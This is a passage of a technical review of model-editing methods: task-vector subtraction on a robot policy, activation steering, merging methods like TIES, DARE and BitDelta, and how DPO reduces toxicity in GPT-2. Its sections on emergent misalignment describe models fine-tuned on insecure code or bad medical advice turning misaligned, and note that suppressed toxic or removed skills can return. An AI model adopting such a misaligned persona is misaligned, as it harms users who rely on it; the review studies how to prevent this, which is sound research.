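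They subtracted the vector for opening the middle drawer from the ten-task model and, in a separate test, added it at the same size. They also tried a random change of the same size.

| Edit | Opening the middle drawer | Putting the bowl on the stove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 100% |
| Subtract the drawer vector | 0% | 100% |
| Add the drawer vector | 50% | 90% |
| Random direction | 75% | 95% |

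Each success rate comes from 20 attempts, so even 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

The sign clearly mattered, but the two edits didn't have opposite effects, since both made the robot worse at opening the drawer. Their average success rate is 25%, 70 points below the unedited model, and each edit is 25 points from that average, so the effect shared by both signs was larger than the effect that reversed with the sign. The unedited model already succeeded almost every time, so adding the vector had almost no room to improve performance and could only overshoot.

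Part of the loss probably comes from making any change this large, because the random edit also caused a 20-point drop. The random edit did more damage to another skill, putting a bowl in the top drawer, which fell from 95% to 40%. Some of the damage that the real edits did to other skills may also be unrelated to their direction.

Another pair of edits differed only in size. The average of the drawer vector and the bowl-on-stove vector points in the same direction as their sum and is half as long. When the researchers added the average to the ten-task model, success rates on the two skills stayed at 90% and 100%, but when they added the sum, the rates fell to 0% and 5%. Adding the average to the base model instead produced a robot that could do neither task, even though adding the drawer vector alone gave it a 95% success rate on the drawer.

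The useful range of coefficients was narrow. The next table shows what happened as the researchers subtracted more of the drawer vector.

| Amount subtracted | Opening the middle drawer | Average of three other skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 60% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 38% |
| 1.3 | 0% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0% |

Subtracting 0.7 of the vector suppressed the skill completely, so larger amounts only damaged the other skills. Different skills had different thresholds. The robot could still push a plate every time after an edit of 0.75, but never after 1. It could still turn on the stove every time at 1, but only 5% of the time at 1.25. At 1.5 the policy failed at everything, so a score of zero there is not evidence about the vector's direction.

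With the amount fixed at 1, the researchers subtracted each of the ten task vectors in turn:

- Five vectors lowered their own skill to 15% or less. The other nine skills kept on average 57.8% of their original success rates.
- Three vectors failed to suppress their own skill, which stayed at 100% in two cases and 30% in the third.
- Two vectors reduced every skill to zero.

An edit could damage other skills even when it failed to suppress its target. Subtracting the vector for turning on the stove left that skill at 100% but cut the other nine to 37% of their original level. The angles between the vectors didn't predict the damage. All ten vectors were nearly perpendicular, yet some edits severely damaged unrelated skills while others left them mostly intact.

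For each of the five successful vectors, the researchers then chose the smallest amount that had fully suppressed the skill and tested it from new starting positions. The robot failed all 20 attempts at each target skill. The other skills kept 52% of their original success rates on average, ranging from 78% with the drawer vector to 4% with the one for putting cream cheese in a bowl. Four of the five edits reduced the success rate of at least one other skill to zero.

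Training on suitable data can be more selective than subtraction. One method raised the loss on the drawer task while lowering it on the other tasks. The other nine skills then averaged 88.3%, compared with 73.9% after subtraction and 93.3% without any edit. Gradient ascent on the drawer task alone reduced all nine skills to zero, similar to how it severely damaged the language and image models of Ilharco and colleagues.

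The results also depend on the training run that produced the vector. The researchers trained the drawer expert three times, and subtracting the full vector left the drawer skill at 0%, 70% and 5%. They also varied the LoRA rank. The rank-16 expert had the largest recorded norm, but subtracting its vector left the skill at 95%, while subtracting the rank-64 expert's vector reduced it to 0% despite a smaller norm. The recorded norms are those of the LoRA factors, and two adapters with equally large factors can have deltas of very different sizes, so this comparison isn't a clean test of size.

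Selectivity was worse on tasks that share movements. On a set of tasks where the robot picks up various objects and puts each in a basket, subtraction suppressed three of four target skills, but the remaining skills averaged only 5.8%.

Subtraction also seems to hide a skill more than erase it. After 250 steps of retraining on the drawer task, the edited policy succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts. A model that had never learned the task still failed all 20 after the same training. The researchers ran this test on only one skill from one training run, but the gap is large. Rewording the instruction didn't bring the skill back, however. The edited policy failed with three paraphrases that the original policy followed at least 80% of the time.

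### Removal, reflection and addition in activation space

Other comparisons along a fixed direction use activation edits made while the model runs. They can show whether sign and size matter, but a permanent weight edit might behave differently.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found that some language models confuse different kinds of goodness. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave −3.77 to a well-formed sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water. They took the difference between the model's average activations on morally good and morally bad actions as a morality direction d. They tried both removing the component along d from the activations (single ablation) and reversing its sign (double ablation).

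Single ablation didn't give reliable results in validation tests, so the main experiments used double ablation. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, double ablation lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. It also raised the correlation between the model's ratings of economic value and actual prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on the layer.

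Reflection doesn't remove moral information, although Cho and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing it. The reflected component may instead cancel moral content that later layers add, since the researchers edited only one layer at a time. Suppose the edited layer passes on a component of 3 along d and later layers add 4, for a total of 7. Deleting the component leaves 4, while reflecting it to −3 leaves 1. Such cancellation would also explain why single ablation was too weak.

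Personality traits show a similar difference between removal and addition. *The Steerable Self* compares ways of changing the Big Five traits in small Llama chat models. Adding a difference-of-means vector shifted the traits up and down, with larger effects from stronger steering, and raised trait scores by about 25% at the best layer. Directional ablation gave no reliable shift, although its effects peaked at the same layers. This is expected if introversion is the opposite of extraversion rather than its absence, because setting the component to zero might then move a response either way, or hardly at all, depending on where it started.

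Steering along a fixed direction can work well with only one sign. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. It tested directions for features that had become less active in misaligned models. Adding some of these directions made the models behave normally again, but many of the same directions did little to misalign the original model when subtracted. Directions for misaligned personas worked with both signs.

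The researchers changed both the sign and the starting model in this test, adding the directions to misaligned models and subtracting them from the original one. The difference in starting model can't fully explain the asymmetry, though, because the persona directions worked in both. More likely, losing a helpful feature isn't enough to produce harmful behavior unless something else is also active.

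### Projecting and steering during training

Intervening on activations along a fixed direction during fine-tuning can also change the weights indirectly. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, used this approach to study emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 models. They computed a persona direction by subtracting a model's average activation on aligned responses from its average on misaligned ones. The table gives the share of responses that were both coherent and misaligned. The random controls use the same kind of intervention along a random direction.

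| Fine-tuning | Intervention | No intervention | Persona direction | Random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32B model, LoRA, insecure code | project out during training | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| 7B model, all weights, bad medical advice | steer away during training | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| 32B model, all weights, bad medical advice | project out after training | 21.4% | 9.8% | about 22% |

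Projecting out the direction, during or after training, reduced misalignment. Steering away from the direction during training doubled misalignment. Misalignment rose in all three training runs, and stronger steering raised it more. In the first run, it rose from 24.0% to 37.8% at a steering strength of 2 and to 51.2% at a strength of 4.

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to the weights compensating for the steering. Suppose fitting the medical data requires a component of 3 along the persona direction. If steering subtracts 4 from every activation, the weights have to produce 7 to reach 3. When the steering stops, all 7 remain. Steering away from a persona during training can therefore have the opposite effect from steering away from it while the model runs. Drake and Eberstadt note that an earlier method, preventative steering, instead adds the persona vector during training, so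 the weights need to produce less of it.

Projection doesn't create the same pressure because it sets the component along the direction to zero, whatever the weights produce. Producing more along that direction therefore can't lower the training loss.

Compensation depends on how much the training loss rises when steering shifts the component along the persona direction a long way, and that depends on the curvature of the loss. At the end of the 7B medical training, moving along this direction had only a small effect on the loss. This seems to conflict with the compensation account, but training tends to flatten the slope of the loss, so a small slope is normal at that point.

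At the start of training, moving the 32B model toward the persona lowered the loss on insecure code more than the loss on secure code, while moving it in a random direction had almost no effect. This helps to explain why projection worked for insecure code. The persona was a shortcut for learning the task, and projection blocked it. The model could still learn the task in another way, and it wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent code responses, compared with 10.4% for the random control. This result comes from a single training run.

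Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the persona direction can backfire when the training data is openly harmful, such as bad medical advice. Their medical experiment doesn't show this, because they subtracted a vector during training instead of projecting the direction out. When they projected it out of a medical model after training, misalignment fell by more than half. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) prevented misalignment entirely in a 14B model by projecting out several persona directions throughout fine-tuning.

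The two training experiments also used models of different sizes, different data and different fine-tuning methods, so the contrast between 1.6% and 49.7% can't be attributed to the type of intervention alone. Steering toward the persona during training on insecure code produced no more misalignment than steering along a random direction. But the 7B model hardly becomes misaligned from insecure code, so any effect would have been hard to detect. A cleaner test would fine-tune the 7B model on the medical data with the same direction projected out in one run, subtracted in another and added in a third, always at the same layers.

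## Which parts of an update carry its effect: signs, sizes and positions

Multiplying a task vector by −1 reverses the sign of every entry. Changing entries separately can show which features of an update produce its effect. An update has three parts: which weights it changes, whether each one goes up or down, and by how much. For example, the update (0.3, −0.1, 0) raises the first weight by 0.3, lowers the second by 0.1, and leaves the third unchanged.

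In *Less is More*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how much of an update can be removed before accuracy falls. They took versions of CLIP fine-tuned on eight image tasks and reset the smallest entries of each task vector to zero. Average accuracy rose slightly at first as they reset more entries, and fell below that of the original fine-tuned models only after they had reset about 70% of them. Resetting the largest entries lowered accuracy from the start.

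They then gave all the remaining entries the same size, kept their signs and scaled the result to its previous length. Accuracy hardly changed, so for these tasks it was enough to know the entries' positions, their signs and a single number for their size.

### TIES: trimming and electing signs

Signs matter in model merging because two task vectors can change the same weight in opposite directions, and averaging them then cancels both changes. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-MERGING*, proposed a method with three steps:

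1. **Trim.** Keep the largest entries of each task vector, typically 20%, and set the others to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the remaining changes from all the models and take the sign of the total.
3. **Merge.** Average only the nonzero changes that have the elected sign.

Suppose three models change a weight by 0.5, 0.3 and −0.6. The total is 0.2, so the elected sign in TIES is positive, and the merged change is the average of only the positive changes, 0.4. A plain average of all three would be 0.07. On eight image tasks with a small CLIP model, TIES reached an average accuracy of 73.6%, compared with 70.1% for adding the task vectors.

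Better signs could improve merged models further. Yadav and colleagues also merged models fine-tuned for eleven language tasks with (IA)³, a method that trains vectors to rescale a model's activations. TIES scored 66.4 with its elected signs and 72.0 with signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks together. The jointly trained model itself scored 73.1.

They also tested signs directly by multiplying some entries of each (IA)³ task vector by −1. Performance fell steadily as they flipped more of the largest 20% or 30% of entries, but flipping the smallest 70% or 80% had little effect.

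### DARE and BitDelta: simplifying the delta

Yu and colleagues used a method called DARE ("drop and rescale") to drop 90% of a model's deltas at random. DARE drops each delta with probability p and multiplies the remaining ones by 1/(1 − p), so the deltas' average contribution to a matrix's output stays the same.

The rescaling is necessary. Yu and colleagues dropped 90% of the deltas in WizardMath-7B, a model fine-tuned for math, and compared its internal activations before and after. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.95 with rescaling but fell to about 0.68 without it.

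The same rescaling can destroy a model's accuracy if the entries kept aren't chosen at random. When Yu and colleagues kept only the largest 30% of a 7B model's deltas, it scored 46.7% on the GSM8K math problems. When they also multiplied those entries by 1/0.3, the score fell to 0.4%. A likely reason is that the largest entries already made up most of the update. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the largest 30% contain 78% of the update's squared length (the sum of the squared entries). Multiplying them by 1/0.3 would then move the model about 2.6 times as far in the update's direction as the full update does.

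BitDelta keeps every sign but discards the individual sizes. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, replace the delta of each matrix with

α · sign(ΔW)

where α is initially the average absolute value of the entries. This takes one bit per weight plus one number per matrix. They then adjust only the α's, by training the compressed model to imitate the fine-tuned one on ordinary text.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
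| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.0 | 13.6 |
| Fine-tuned chat model | 45.3 | 22.7 |
| Signs with average size | 41.1 | 18.3 |
| Signs with adjusted size | 45.0 | 20.2 |

Adjusting one number per matrix restored most of the lost truthfulness and some of the lost math ability. The version of the 70B chat model with average sizes scored 41.6 on TruthfulQA, below the base model's 44.8. After adjustment it scored 51.4, close to the chat model's 52.8.

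### Changing the sizes and keeping the signs

In *On the Editability of Delta Parameters in Post-Trained Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied these properties one at a time in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a small reasoning model and CLIP. In tests on Llama 3 8B, they kept every sign and changed the sizes in several ways.

One test raised each size to the power 0.5 or 1.5, which kept the sizes in the same order, and then rescaled them to restore the original average. Before rescaling, a power of 0.5 turns sizes 1 and 4 into 1 and 2, and a power of 1.5 turns them into 1 and 8. Another test shuffled the sizes among the weights, so the set of sizes stayed the same but their positions changed.

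| Benchmark | Original | Power 0.5 | Power 1.5 | All sizes shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (math) | 75.51 | 74.67 | 75.36 | 70.13 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.82 | 65.53 | 64.89 | 65.98 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 62.20 | 62.46 | 61.95 | 63.05 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.65 | 51.41 | 52.21 | 50.65 |

Only shuffling had a clear effect, and only on math. Some of the stable scores are weak evidence because post-training had changed them little. It had added roughly 25 points on GSM8K but no more than about six on ARC-Challenge, so even a badly damaged update couldn't have lowered the ARC-Challenge score much.

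If the entries follow a normal distribution, the power test also changes the update's direction in parameter space only slightly. The transformed updates have cosines of about 0.96 and 0.98 with the original, compared with about 0.64 after shuffling.

In a harsher test, Tang and colleagues discarded the original sizes and drew new ones from a uniform or normal distribution, or made them all equal. They also varied the average size from 0.1 to 3 times the original. The three distributions gave nearly identical results when they had the same average, but performance dropped noticeably as the average moved away from the original. Performance was more sensitive to the average than to any other property of size they tested. In their 2024 paper on editing deltas, they had already found that slight changes to BitDelta's average size could lower performance steeply.

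A short calculation suggests why the average matters more than the shape. Let δ be an original entry, and let s be its new size, chosen without regard to the old one. The new update has the same signs, so its expected movement along the original update, as a fraction of the original's length, is

average(s) · average(|δ|) / average(δ²)

This formula depends on the new sizes only through their average. For a given average, their distribution affects how far the update moves the weights in other directions, but not how far it moves them along the original one.

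The sizes of individual entries still contain some useful information. Tang and colleagues modified BitDelta by sorting the entries of a delta into groups by size and giving each group its own average. Performance on GSM8K and TruthfulQA improved as they added groups, and with 16 groups it came close to the original model's.

### Flipping the signs

To test signs, Tang and colleagues generalized DARE. They chose a random fraction p of the entries and multiplied them by k, then multiplied all the others by

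(1 − kp) / (1 − p)

This factor makes the average multiplier equal to 1, because pk + (1 − p)(1 − kp)/(1 − p) = 1. DARE is the case k = 0. A negative k flips the signs of the chosen entries, and k = −1 does so without changing their sizes.

Many signs turned out to be expendable under this procedure. Llama 3 8B still performed reasonably on GSM8K with up to 60% of the signs flipped. On several image tasks, CLIP lost almost no accuracy with 90% flipped. In larger language models, the researchers flipped signs with k = −0.5, which also halves the size of the flipped entries:

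| Model | Original GSM8K score | 30% flipped | 50% flipped | 70% flipped | 90% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.28 | 91.05 | 90.75 | 90.83 | 86.73 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 64.29 | 64.59 | 64.82 | 63.84 | 59.29 |

These results seem to contradict those of Yadav and colleagues, who found that flipping the signs of large entries made models much worse. But Yadav and colleagues did not change the other entries, while Tang and colleagues enlarged them to compensate.

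### The sign of the whole movement

Suppose an update has ten entries, each equal to 1. Flipping the signs of six and multiplying the other four by 4 gives six entries of −1 and four of 4. The total is still 10, so the update moves the weights just as far along the original direction in parameter space. Its squared length rises from 10 to 70 because it now also moves them in other directions. Without the rescaling, the total would be −2, and the update would move the weights slightly backward along the original direction.

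In general, the expected movement along the original update stays at 1, measured as a fraction of the original's length. The expected squared length grows from 1 to 1 + I, where

I = p(1 − k)² / (1 − p)

Tang and colleagues call I the editing intensity. For an update with many entries, the cosine between the edited and original updates is about 1/√(1 + I).

| Edit | Multiplier for the other entries | I | Cosine with the original | Net movement without rescaling |
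| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Drop 90% | 10 | 9 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Flip 30% | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.61 | 0.4 |
| Flip 60% | 4 | 6 | 0.38 | −0.2 |
| Flip 90% | 19 | 36 | 0.16 | −0.8 |

This geometric reading is an inference from the paper's formula, not one of its results. It suggests that an update's overall direction matters more than the signs of its individual entries. An update with 60% of its signs flipped can still work because the enlarged entries outweigh the flipped ones. Negation reverses the whole update, so no entries remain to offset the flipped ones.

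The rest of the edited update resembles an edit in a random direction. With 60% of the signs flipped, this random part is √6 (about 2.4) times as long as the original update. Random edits had no measurable effect on GPT-2 but made the robot policy worse.

The same reasoning fits the TIES flip test. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the largest 20% contain about 65% of the squared length. Flipping them without rescaling gives a net movement of 1 − 2 × 0.65 = −0.3, while flipping the other 80% gives +0.3. Since flipping the smaller entries did so little harm, the largest ones may have contained an even greater share of the squared length in the real task vectors.

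A direct test would be to flip 60% of the update's signs in Llama 3 8B and leave the other entries at their original size. If the geometric interpretation is right, the model should lose all the benefit of post-training, even though this edit would change the weights much less than the rescaled version did.

### Editing intensity and its limits

Tang and colleagues derived the intensity I of an edit from its effect on the loss, which they expanded around the post-trained weights, as in saliency estimates for pruning. The first-order effects of the random changes average out to zero, but their variance is proportional to I, as is the expected increase in loss from curvature. Flipping a given share of signs has four times the intensity of dropping the same share of entries, which explains why models tolerate fewer flips than drops.

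Llama 3 8B's performance on GSM8K fell almost not at all at intensities up to 2, but declined as intensity rose further. The tables above suggest that this limit isn't universal. In Llama 3 70B, flipping 70% of the signs with k = −0.5, an intensity of 5.25, lowered the score by less than half a point.

A low intensity doesn't guarantee safety either, because the predicted damage also depends on the size of the original delta. Yu and colleagues found an extreme case in WizardCoder, a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which is itself Llama 2 with a lot of additional training on code. The entries of WizardCoder's delta from Code Llama were usually below 0.0002, but many entries of its delta from Llama 2 exceeded 0.01. Dropping 10% of this larger delta has an intensity of only 0.11, but it reduced WizardCoder's score on a coding test from 63.4% to zero.

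Difficult problems suffer first. Tang and colleagues sorted the GSM8K problems by difficulty and tested Llama 3 8B at three intensities:

| Intensity | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (original) | 88.8% | 58.6% |
| 1 | 90.2% | 58.2% |
| 9 | 85.4% | 46.6% |
| 20.25 | 33.3% | 4.3% |

The kinds of mistakes changed as well. At an intensity of 1, the approach was sound except for one faulty step in 45% of the sampled wrong answers, and the model misunderstood the problem in 24%. At 20.25, single faulty steps fell to 17%, misunderstandings rose to 52%, and another 17% of the answers were repetitive or otherwise degenerate text. An edit that looks harmless on easy questions may therefore have weakened the model's reasoning.

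### Sizes in different layers

Scaling an update by a single coefficient across the whole model can make it too small in some layers and too large in others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAGIC*, enlarged a task vector slightly in one layer at a time and measured the effect on accuracy. A few layers were very sensitive to enlargement, and they were largely the same ones across tasks.

Merging often makes updates too small. Trimming shortens a task vector by setting entries to zero, and averaging shortens it further unless the vectors all point the same way. For example, the average of eight perpendicular vectors of equal length is about 35% as long as each one.

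MAGIC corrects the size of the merged update separately in each layer. It compares the merged model with the separately fine-tuned ones, using the lengths of their task vectors, the sizes of the changes they make to activations, or both. As a precaution, it allows the update only to shrink in the ten most sensitive layers and only to grow in the others.

With both comparisons, average accuracy on the eight image tasks rose from 69.1% to 78.9% for plain addition of task vectors, and from 81.3% to 85.6% for a more advanced merging method. Tuning the overall coefficient probably wouldn't have achieved this, since addition with a tuned coefficient reached only 70.1% in tests by Yadav and colleagues. When Li and colleagues merged two Llama 2 models, correcting only the lengths of the updates raised the average score from 43.2 to 51.2.

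The length of an update can also be a poor measure of its effect. Correcting lengths alone made two of the more advanced image merges slightly worse, by 0.8 and 1.1 points. In one of these, the update appeared too large judging by the lengths but too small judging by the activations.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Comparisons of training methods also show that a much smaller update can improve a model just as much. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple before Integration*, compared two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The supervised task vector was about 30 times as long as the reinforcement learning one, but the two models performed similarly, averaging 44.1 and 45.5 on six math benchmarks, compared with 19.0 for the base model.

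The difference in size between supervised and reinforcement learning updates varies widely across experiments. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained LoRAs on a 1.5B reasoning model and found average lengths of 7.4 for supervised updates and 0.03 for reinforcement learning updates, a ratio of nearly 250. About 93% of the entries in the supervised updates were larger than 0.00001, compared with about 20% in the reinforcement learning updates. The reinforcement learning updates still produced larger gains on the tasks they were trained on, averaging 6.8 points compared with 4.0. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the supervised updates were only 2.4 times as large as the reinforcement learning updates in one model and 6.9 times as large in another.

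An editor therefore can't judge a task vector's strength from its length, or assume that a coefficient that suits one vector will suit another. Scaling Yuan's two vectors to the same length would require multiplying the reinforcement-learning update by 30.

Such a large gap also causes problems for merging methods that compare entries by size. In TIES, the model with the larger changes determines the sign of nearly every merged entry. Merging Yuan's two models with TIES gave an average score of 37.8, worse than either model alone, and DARE gave 14.5. But the smaller update could still contribute. Yuan and colleagues kept the largest 30% of each vector's entries, rescaled each vector to its original length and added both with a coefficient of 1. The result scored 47.8, better than either model alone. Searching for the best pair of coefficients raised the score to 49.3.

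Yuan and colleagues found that 44.9% of the entries in the two vectors had opposite signs. This is close to the roughly 50% expected by chance for two unrelated vectors, though they describe the conflict as severe. When they kept only the largest 10% of each vector, conflicts fell to 7.1%, probably mostly because the vectors shared fewer positions. If the two sets of positions were unrelated, only 10% of the entries kept in one vector would also be kept in the other, and about half of those, or 5%, would conflict by chance.

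In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) divided updates in another way, using the rank-one components of the original matrix. One part of an update changes only the strengths of these components. The rest connects their input and output directions in new combinations or uses directions that the components didn't cover. In 24 of 25 training stages that had improved a model's math scores, discarding the changes in strength lowered the score by at most 4.3 points.

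The exception was a 1.5B model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points. It often went back and forth without reaching an answer, and used the word "Wait" 172 times per response instead of 46.

The results suggest that post-training works mainly by changing which inputs produce which outputs, which rescaling the existing components can't do. But a matrix with r components has only r strengths, compared with r² possible connections between their inputs and outputs, so the discarded changes in strength may often have been a small share of the update. Discarding a random part of the same size would test whether the strengths matter less than the rest of the update.

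## Toxic text: deleting components compared with what preference training does

Researchers have used both removals and signed updates to make language models write less toxic text. Ilharco and colleagues applied a signed update to GPT-2 by subtracting a toxic task vector. Preference training also produces a signed update, but the training data and the optimizer determine its sign and size, rather than the person editing the model.

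Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It minimizes

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred text, y⁻ the rejected text, π the model in training, π_ref a frozen copy of the original, σ the logistic function, and β a constant that controls how closely the model stays to the copy. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, this avoids training a separate reward model.

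### The toxic vectors stay in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters, before and after DPO. Each neuron i in its MLPs has a read vector kᵢ and a write vector vᵢ, usually called the key and value vectors. For an input x, the MLP outputs

Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x)

Here σ is the MLP's nonlinear function and mᵢ is the neuron's activation. To find neurons that promote toxic text, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, to recognize toxic comments from the last layer's residual stream. The probe was 94% accurate, and its weights give a toxicity direction d in activation space. The write vectors closest to d raised the probability of swear words and insults.

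The DPO training set contained 24,576 generated pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

DPO hardly changed the toxic write vectors, and every parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the toxic neurons became less active because small changes in earlier layers added up to a fairly consistent offset in the residual stream, which moved it away from the states that trigger these neurons. The model could still write toxic text, since toxicity returned to its original level when Lee and colleagues made a few toxic neurons easier to trigger.

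Most write vectors in the layers just before the toxic neurons moved in the opposite direction from the offset. They still contributed to it because inactive neurons in GPT-2 have slightly negative activations. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and its write vector moves by −0.01 along the offset, its output moves by +0.001 along the offset. Across 4,000 such neurons, the total is 4.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that toxicity information can survive DPO. When DPO used probes to select the preferred texts, toxicity fell from 0.23 to about 0.15, but newly trained probes could still recognize toxic text very well. Selecting texts with probes may have led the model to keep this information, so ordinary DPO might preserve less of it.

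### Many small shifts

If DPO works mainly by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, then lowering them in the original model should reproduce most of DPO's effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, using GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They trained each model with DPO on Lee's pairs and picked the 256 neurons whose write vectors were most closely aligned with the toxicity direction. They then set those neurons' activations in the original model to their average values in the DPO-trained model.

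| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons set to post-DPO values | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| All neurons that reduced toxicity set to post-DPO values | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
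| 1% shifts in 55% of neurons | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

The toxic neurons therefore explain at most about a quarter of DPO's effect. Earlier versions of the study used other methods and reached different estimates. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* deactivated the neurons and attributed 31.8% of the effect to them, while *Toxic Neurons Aren’t Enough to Explain DPO* measured their contributions along the probe and arrived at 4.9%.

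To find the rest of DPO's effect, Yang and colleagues calculated each neuron's contribution to toxicity, mᵢ(vᵢ·d), before and after DPO. It fell in 52% to 58% of neurons and rose in the rest. They divided the neurons with reduced contributions into four groups, by whether the write vector pointed toward or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative. Activations fell in the toxic-aligned groups and rose in the other two. Setting the activations in all four groups to their post-DPO values reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models, and reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma.

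This is weaker evidence about DPO than it seems, because the way the neurons were selected guarantees the pattern. DPO barely changes vᵢ, so a toxic-aligned neuron can contribute less only if its activation falls. Across all neurons, Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a neuron's alignment with the probe and the change in its activation (0.004 or less). The four groups also leave out every neuron that DPO pushed toward toxicity, which helps explain how they could outperform DPO.

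A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses only the probe and the original model. It changes each selected activation to

m′ = m − α|m| · sign(v·d)

With α = 0.01, every shift is 1% of the activation, and its sign always moves the neuron's output away from toxicity. When applied to 55% of the neurons, this edit matched DPO in Llama and beat it in the other three models. Perplexity rose less than with DPO, or not at all. But a measure of word overlap with real Wikipedia text, which started at about 0.2, fell by 0.01 to 0.03, while DPO hardly changed it.

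Such small shifts can have a large effect because the original contributions mostly cancel. For example, if 1,000 neurons each add 1 along d and 990 each subtract 1, the total is only 10.

- Deleting five of the neurons that add lowers the total to 5.
- Shrinking every activation by 1% lowers it to 9.9.
- Shifting every activation by 1% away from toxicity lowers it by 19.9, to −9.9.

The last two edits change each neuron by the same amount and differ only in the signs of the changes. Yang and colleagues edited activations, but multiplying each neuron's write vector by 0.99 or 1.01 would build nearly the same change into the weights if the neuron's activation usually has the same sign.

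Whether a neuron counts as toxic also depends on the direction used to measure toxicity. When Yang and colleagues used three toxicity directions in GPT-2 medium instead of one, about 75% of neurons had write vectors that pointed toward toxicity along at least one direction and away from it along another. Shifting such a neuron's activation would reduce one aspect of toxicity and increase another.

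Deleting toxic neurons outright also reduces toxicity only slightly. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) set the activations of the 500 most toxic neurons to zero. The toxicity score fell by 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. They argue that the remaining neurons can combine to produce the same toxic output.

The signs of the activations may be another reason. Yang and colleagues report that in GPT-2 medium, most of the 100 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity have negative average activations. Such a neuron normally pushes the output away from toxicity, so setting its activation to zero moves the output slightly toward it.

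### Projecting out a toxic subspace

Removal works much better when it deletes directions from the MLPs' output instead of whole neurons. The method of Uppaal and colleagues, ProFS, looks for these directions in pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. It assumes that the two embeddings in a pair have the form

x_toxic = a₁μ + Bf + C + noise
x_clean = a₂μ + C + noise

where μ is the average embedding, which mostly encodes common words, B contains the toxic directions, f says how strongly each is present, and C is the context the sentences share. Subtracting one embedding from the other cancels C, and projecting out μ removes the first term. What remains is the toxic part Bf, without its component along μ, plus noise.

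ProFS stacks these differences into a matrix T and uses singular value decomposition to find the k directions that account for most of their variation. It then projects these directions out of the MLP matrices that write to the residual stream.

The two texts in a real pair don't share exactly the same context. In one layer of GPT-2 medium, the top two directions corresponded to swear words and similar language, but the next two corresponded to topics such as politics. Uppaal and colleagues chose k by cross-validation, which gave 2 for this model and 10 for models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. In the larger models, average scores on seven general tests changed by less than one point.

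The choice of layers matters even more. Removing the directions from layers 15 to 24 of GPT-2 medium lowered toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8%, but removing them from layers 1 to 10 raised it to 74.6%. Editing all 24 layers left toxicity nearly unchanged at 49.8% and increased perplexity from 29.7 to 46.3.

ProFS needs very little data. The table shows toxicity in GPT-2 medium when both methods used the same number of pairs.

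| Pairs | DPO | ProFS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 47.9% | 40.7% |
| 50 | 47.4% | 30.6% |
| 500 | 37.6% | 26.8% |
| 1,000 | 37.6% | 26.6% |
| 500, half with reversed labels | 51.4% | 28.2% |

Results from very small samples varied widely. With five pairs, the standard deviation was about four percentage points for both methods.

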